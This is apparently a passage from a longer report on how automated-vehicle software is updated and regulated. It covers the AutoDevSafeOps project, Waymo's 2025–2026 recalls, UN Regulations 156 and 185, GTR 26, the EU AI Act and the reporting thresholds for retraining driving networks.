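AutoDevSafeOps, a German research project, ran from October 2022 to September 2025. In *MANNHEIM*, Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025) describe its seven-phase cycle: plan, create, verify, package, configure, release and monitor. The project's partners developed more than 80 building blocks for this cycle. These include tools that detect when a car's input data drift from what its network was trained on, methods for validating updates in shadow mode, and formal contracts that specify what a component guarantees under given conditions. For example, a contract for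 the cruise car's brakes might guarantee a deceleration of 6 m/s² on a dry road.

Fraunhofer IKS, which Trapp directs, used such contracts to link the safety requirements of the whole vehicle to the guarantees of its parts. Runtime monitors check the contracts while the car drives and trigger a countermeasure if one fails. *AutoDevSafeOps* reports that the institute evaluated all its concepts in digital twins (virtual copies of a system) and in real vehicles.

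The project had four use cases:

- validating and improving functions with field data;
- testing updates on emulated control units before they reach a vehicle;
- updating automated vehicles that cooperate with one another over the air;
- documenting where software came from along the supply chain.

One of the functions Fraunhofer IKS built helps a car through construction zones. The institute validated it with synthetic field data and tracked safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in a safety case still hold. Synthetic data can show that the tools work together, but they are weaker evidence that developers will learn the right lesson from a real failure. In their summary, Klöss and colleagues conclude, without giving figures, that the project's methods shorten the time to a safe update and that safe continuous development of vehicle software is possible.

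Nouri's doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (2026), uses interviews and a systematic literature review to identify what slows down DevSafeOps, which is DevOps with the required safety activities included. Volvo Cars supported the thesis. The main difficulty Nouri identifies is that a company needs to respond quickly to an incident, but every update has to go through rigorous safety processes. Changing regulations and customer requirements add to the work.

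Nouri's remedies indicate where the delays arise. Several companies often share the development of one car, so the thesis adapts a hazard analysis method for teams that work separately. It also uses groups of language models to draft hazard analyses, and it generates rule-based driving code and tests it in a simulator. For learned functions, the training data serve as the requirements, but dangerous scenes are too rare to collect enough of them, so Nouri edits reconstructed road scenes to produce more.

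Faster analysis helps only if engineers can trust it, and Nouri defines safeguards for the steps that involve fewer people. If a language model drafts the impact analysis and overlooks the lane-change software, later tests may never cover that software.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which operates a large driverless fleet, issued recalls in 2025 and 2026 to fix failures found in the field. It owns its cars and can update them remotely, so a recall does not require a workshop visit. Waymo reported three of these recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

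| Recall | First event in Waymo's report | First restriction on driving | Software fix in all affected cars | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | 17 November 2025, after 56 days | Yes, after the fix |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | The same day | In development on 6 May 2026 | Yes, under the restrictions |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After meetings that began on 20 April | 29 June 2026, after 79 days | Yes, before the software fix |

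Waymo does not state in the three reports whether it retrained a network, and it does not describe a separate runtime limiter. The recalls are therefore better evidence about the controlled update than about combining a limiter with learning. They also show that a limiter's log could miss some failures. Waiting for a school bus, stopping before deep water and staying out of a closed lane have little to do with the distance to the car ahead, so a minimum-gap limiter would not have been triggered in most of these events.

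#### School buses

Waymo's cars had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. An impact analysis could have caught this only by checking how the new predictions affected an older feature.

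The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the defect happened on 22 September. Waymo had apparently found no problem during the earlier weeks of limited use. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

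With the new software, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over waiting for the school bus. That sounds like a change in which of two rules takes priority, although retraining may have contributed to the release's other improvements around school buses.

The violations continued, and the Austin school district had reported a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district told CBS News that it had asked Waymo not to operate while children were getting on and off buses, and that Waymo refused. This restriction would have protected the children while the company found out whether its fix worked.

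At least one later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an event in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Replaying the September event would not have tested for this failure, because the software stopped correctly and the remote assistant made the mistake.

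Some of the earlier cases may also have had other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Atlanta's schools had counted six violations "since May" 2025, so the first apparently came before the August release.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo had updated its cars. The update therefore did not end the problem, but the rate of violations may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the fix had been in use for almost a year by the time the inquiry opened. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. To judge the fix, the regulator would need the number of violations and the number of encounters with stopped school buses, both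 before and after the update.

#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads* reports that the flood swept the car away.

Waymo restricted its cars' operation on the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The restriction applied to all 3,791 affected cars, but it did not change how a car responds to water. Rolling back the software would not have helped, because the recall covers versions going back to March 2022. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) asked it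 for an amended report describing that remedy.

The interim measure failed a month later in Atlanta. Waymo said the streets flooded before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Advisories are only one input to Waymo's weather monitoring, but any restriction that relies on forecasts can miss a sudden storm or a burst water main.

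One of the newspaper's videographers was in a Waymo that got stuck three times that day, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is right, this failure differed from the one in San Antonio, where the car recognised the water and slowed down. Retraining on the San Antonio event with the label "stop" might teach a network what to do about water it has detected, but not how to detect water it misses.

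Waymo also paused its service in San Francisco in November 2026 after robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It is unclear whether the recalled defect, which concerns faster roads, caused this.

#### Freeway construction zones

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo then limited freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures that made the cars better at noticing and responding to closures.

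These measures did not prevent a second kind of failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes.

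Waymo began to install new software on 16 June and had updated all cars capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The changes are of several kinds:

| Change | Probable kind |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | Retraining, perhaps with added rules |
| More weight on construction zones compared with other hazards | Changed priorities or retraining |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a construction zone | Added rule |
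| Better identification of planned zones, and more remote assistance | Change in operations |

The classification is an inference from Waymo's short descriptions. The lower speed resembles a runtime limiter because it reduces the harm when recognition is uncertain. If the new recognition software still misses some cones, a car that detects signs of a construction zone will drive through it more slowly. The lower speed gives no protection when the car detects no such signs, as may have happened on some of the ramps in Phoenix.

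Waymo started to reopen freeways to its cars on 25 June, four days before the rollout was complete. It filed its report on 2 July, too soon to show whether the fix would last. The events had come in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another, so even a few weeks without an event would be weak evidence of the long-term rate.

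## What vehicle regulation says about learning and updates

Waymo released its recall fixes without waiting for a regulator's approval, because US law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In Europe and Japan, an authority has to approve a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and a retrained network may need approval too. Vehicle rules can determine whether a driving function may change itself in use, who must approve a retrained version, and which out-of-envelope events the company has to record or report.

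### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems in June 2026. The texts are meant to prevent a patchwork of national rules, according to UN News (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The vehicles it covers include cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is the counterpart for a group of countries that includes the United States and China.

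Both texts apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, so they don't cover the cruise controller as long as a driver supervises it. If it also steered, it would come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance and has been in force since September 2024. That regulation has sections on monitoring, software identification and changes to an approved vehicle.

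After the June vote, Regulation No. 185 was still a draft and not yet binding. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be legally adopted and enter into force when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. A country that objects is not bound by it.

GTR 26 takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. China has acted quickly. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published a mandatory standard for automated driving systems on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

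*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities in the EU approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Both UN texts require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on the road, and monitor it after release. The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity". The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and authorities may ask for further tests or demonstrations.

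The texts rely more on this evidence than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to apply it, as long as they explain their choice.

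This approach suits learned functions in one respect, since developers cannot train a network to pass a known test. But it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. For example, the assessor has to know that retraining can change the limiter's coverage, and has to ask for the coverage to be measured again.

Summaries of the two texts mention no special rule for onboard learning. The clearest statement is in a UN document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, which describes practice and has no legal force. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, learning in regulated safety systems "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate and reassess before releasing it as a controlled software update.

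In May 2026 the drafting group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of topics for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, Japan proposed a separate discussion of end-to-end systems, in which a single network handles everything from perception to driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's concerns include how hard it is to reproduce such a network's behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Retraining makes both problems worse, because the version involved in an accident may no longer be the one in use.

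### When a retrained version needs approval

UN Regulation No. 156, which has been in force since 2021, governs software updates. A manufacturer first has to obtain a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it prepares, checks and delivers updates. The certificate lasts for at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer then has to:

1. identify every software version, old and new, and record a checksum or similar data that reveals whether the software has changed;
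2. find out which other systems in the vehicle depend on the updated one;
3. work out whether the update affects any characteristic on which an existing approval rests;
4. work out whether it adds or alters functions compared with the approved vehicle;
5. document the results so that the authority can inspect them.

If the update affects an approved system, the manufacturer contacts the authority that granted the approval. The authority decides whether the old approval still covers the vehicle, whether to extend it after further checks, or whether the vehicle needs a new approval. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the result.

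Approved software also has an identification number, the RXSWIN, which has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cruise networks with different weights could therefore share a number, although the manufacturer must distinguish them in its own register.

The table applies these criteria to three changes to the cruise controller, assuming the controller is part of an approved system. The outcomes are inferences, since the regulation does not discuss neural networks.

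| Change | Effect on the approved system | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network brakes earlier for slow lorries | Same function, same limits, different behaviour | Manufacturer may conclude that the approval still applies |
| Minimum gap falls from 79 m to 39 m | Alters a safety measure described in the approval documents | Authority decides whether to extend the approval |
| Network also learns to change lanes | Adds a function | Extended or new approval |

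The first row is the weak point because the manufacturer makes the initial judgement, and a retrained network can look like a minor change on paper. In simulated tests by Terrosi and colleagues, crashes with the limiter increased after further training, although the car's functions stayed the same. Regulation No. 156 requires checks on how a company manages an update but does not set a driving test that would reveal such an increase. The safety case and the monitoring required by Regulation No. 185 would have to reveal it.

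Regulation No. 156 also requires that a car be able to return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not oblige a company to roll back an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly.

The rules on updates are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed amendments to the provisions on software identification and updates. A month later, the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System" that would regulate a company's procedures for data, model development, testing and change control. GlobalAutoRegs notes that model updates would then not need re-approval. This would shorten the time between a logged event and a released fix, but authorities would lose a chance to examine the specific network that customers receive.

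### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, without prior approval from any authority. The standards do not specify how well an automated system must drive or how it may learn. A company can therefore release a retrained network on its own responsibility, although some states, such as California, require a permit for driverless operation.

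Federal regulation applies mainly after deployment. Manufacturers must identify safety defects promptly and recall the affected vehicles, a duty that NHTSA cites in its order on crash reporting. The agency can investigate when it suspects a defect, as it did over the way Waymo's vehicles behaved around school buses.

The main exception to this hands-off approach might have been a standard for behavioural competencies, the things an automated car must be able to do, such as yielding to an ambulance. So far, NHTSA has included the subject only in a plan for voluntary guidance, which would not bind manufacturers. It opened a public consultation on the guidance on 31 July 2026 and listed "ADS System Capabilities and Behavioral Competencies" as a possible chapter. GlobalAutoRegs gives the closing date as 31 July 2027, which NHTSA may extend. The agency intends to publish draft chapters one at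 a time and combine them later.

GTR 26 could also lead to binding rules. Before the June vote, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including how the US position on it could relate to future domestic action. The request leaves room for a rule but does not commit the agency to one.

The recall system also creates a difficulty for onboard learning. A company that recalls software must identify the vehicles with the defect. Waymo could list its cars because they all ran the same faulty release. If each car had trained its own network, the company might have had to test every car separately or recall the whole fleet.

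### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act of 2024, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with continued learning more directly than the vehicle rules do. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and it needs a new one after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance with the Act's safety requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose.

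The Act allows for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

For the cruise controller, an adjustable headway between 2.7 and 3.5 s would fit this description well. A statement that the network's weights will change in response to data, without set limits, would not fit it, because nobody could say in advance how the car would then drive. The provision is closest to the adaptations that Diemert and Weber call Type I, in which developers have shown every permitted setting to be safe.

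However, neither provision applies directly to type-approved vehicles. Under Article 2 of the Act, only a handful of its articles apply to products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's two main vehicle approval laws. The legislators wanted to keep vehicles within their existing approval system. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle approval laws.

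The instruction covers requirements such as risk management, data quality, automatic logging and human oversight. Under one of these requirements, developers of systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. For example, a car might train on its own limiter's false interventions. The rules on substantial modification and on changes determined in advance are in other parts of the Act, so the Commission does not have to carry them over.

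The Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles is based on one of these two laws, so later amendments to the regulation could add the requirements on logging and learning. Until they do, a carmaker cannot rely on the AI Act's allowance to justify a network that changes itself.

### Voluntary standards

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) add some practical detail. They are not law, but a manufacturer can use them as evidence that its procedures are sound.

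ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A cruise network that fails to recognise a motorcycle is a typical case. Under the standard, developers should search before release for conditions that trigger such failures, and keep monitoring in the field for ones they did not foresee. This is a reason to log novel situations as well as breaches of the safety limits.

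ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking to machine learning. It covers training data quality, the testing of learned components, the safety argument for them, and the measures a company takes during operation. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a form ISO uses for subjects where it expects to revise its advice.

ISO 24089 (2023) covers the engineering of software updates: the company's organisation, the servers and vehicles involved, the update package and the campaign that delivers it. It complements Regulation No. 156 but cannot replace the authority's decision on whether an approval still applies.

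Such standards may gain influence by being listed as references in UN guidance. One proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would keep two Chinese national standards, one on functional safety and one on the safety of the intended functionality, among the references that manufacturers can use to put their safety policy into practice.

### Which events the rules capture

A duty to monitor vehicles in use could in principle produce the data developers need for retraining, but reporting thresholds are far above the level at which a limiter acts.

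The UN texts call the most serious events "critical occurrences". Their reporting thresholds are based on the triggers of the event data recorder, which saves data around a crash, according to an industry paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. In passenger cars, one trigger is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 0.15 s. That is about 15 m/s², and even good brakes on a dry road rarely exceed 9 m/s². A limiter that brakes at 6 m/s² changes the speed by only 3.2 km/h in that time, so no successful intervention can reach this threshold.

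Thresholds for lorries and buses are less settled. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would let manufacturers of heavy vehicles choose their own change-in-speed threshold, because the rules for these vehicles' recorders have no suitable one. The recorders' trigger for sudden deceleration might catch a limiter's braking but, according to the industry paper, it is too sensitive for storing detailed data over several months.

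An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, comes closer to requiring a log of interventions. The car must record the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre, and a braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as one. Each entry contains the type of event, its reason where appropriate, the date and time, and the software version. The table shows which events from the cruise example would leave an official record if all these rules applied to it.

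| Event | Crash-recorder trigger | Emergency-manoeuvre record | US crash report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter brakes at 4 m/s², no contact | No | No | No |
| Limiter brakes at 6 m/s², no contact | No | Yes | No |
| Car meets a novel scene and passes through safely | No | No | No |
| Car hits the vehicle ahead at 18 m/s | Yes | Yes, if it braked hard first | Yes |

The last column refers to a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA uses the reports to identify crashes that deserve further investigation. In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to continue the order for three years, with lighter requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

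The UN texts also require reports on some events without a crash, including failures to meet the regulation's requirements and performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk. A car that drives into a flooded road might qualify under either category. The accompanying guidance document, which went to the World Forum's November 2026 session, explains the categories without adding obligations. Its drafters disagreed about what the categories should cover.

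Several of their proposals would narrow the categories. One, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, deletes a reference to identified reductions in safety margins, the phrase that comes closest to describing a series of limit breaches. Another, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, removes "collision" as an example of failing the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or someone else's fault. That is a fair point about blame, but developers can learn from a collision regardless of who caused it.

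### Whether required reports can train a network

In the invented fleet, crash reports would cover the 20 crashes missing from the limiter's log but none of the 2,080 interventions. Reports are therefore most useful for pointing developers to failures that their triggers did not detect.

Crash reports and time-stamped entries make poor training examples. Twenty events are very few, and the records lack most of the data needed to train a network, such as the camera images and the command that the limiter rejected. The company may have this data in its own recordings, but it needs its own logging system to make sure.

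The rules do not firmly require a company to learn from what it reports. A European Commission proposal of April 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), clarifies the link between monitoring and analysis and system updates and continuous improvement. It also removes the word "expected" from the explanation so that nobody reads the guidance as creating an obligation.

The Commission has studied safety performance indicators that register danger before a crash, which could make official data more useful. Its researchers tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving, using a set of recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs gives a score of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A regulator that collected such indicators would see a fleet's following distances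 shrinking even if its limiters never intervened. However, a network cannot train on the indicators because they are summary figures.

The other effort is a UN task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios, which has scheduled its first meeting for 17 December 2026. If companies shared detailed scenarios, a motorcycle cut-in recorded by one company could become a test for all the others. It is too early to know what they will be willing to share. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as still "conceptual, not yet operational".

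### Room for onboard learning

Regulation No. 156 does not ban onboard learning, but its record-keeping requirements would make it difficult. A lawyer might argue that the regulation does not apply, because it defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and a car that adjusts its own weights receives no package. The manufacturer would still need a register of the approved software with checksums, and the weights would no longer match it after the first adjustment. If 3,000 cars each retrained every night, the register would need more than a million new versions a year, and someone would have to assess how each one affects the approval.

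The rules for type-approved vehicles make onboard learning impractical but do not clearly forbid it. Tuning parameters within a range the authority has already examined fits these rules much better, because the approved software does not change. Offline retraining fits best, because it produces one version that the manufacturer can identify, test and submit. US federal law does not rule out onboard learning, but the company bears the consequences if a car learns to do something dangerous.

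A carmaker could argue that its limiter makes onboard learning a Type 0 adaptation, so new weights need no fresh assessment. The minimum-gap limiter could not support that argument, because Regulation No. 185 requires the safety case to cover the entire driving task, including failures that a minimum gap does not prevent, such as braking for no reason, entering a flooded road or passing a stopped school bus.
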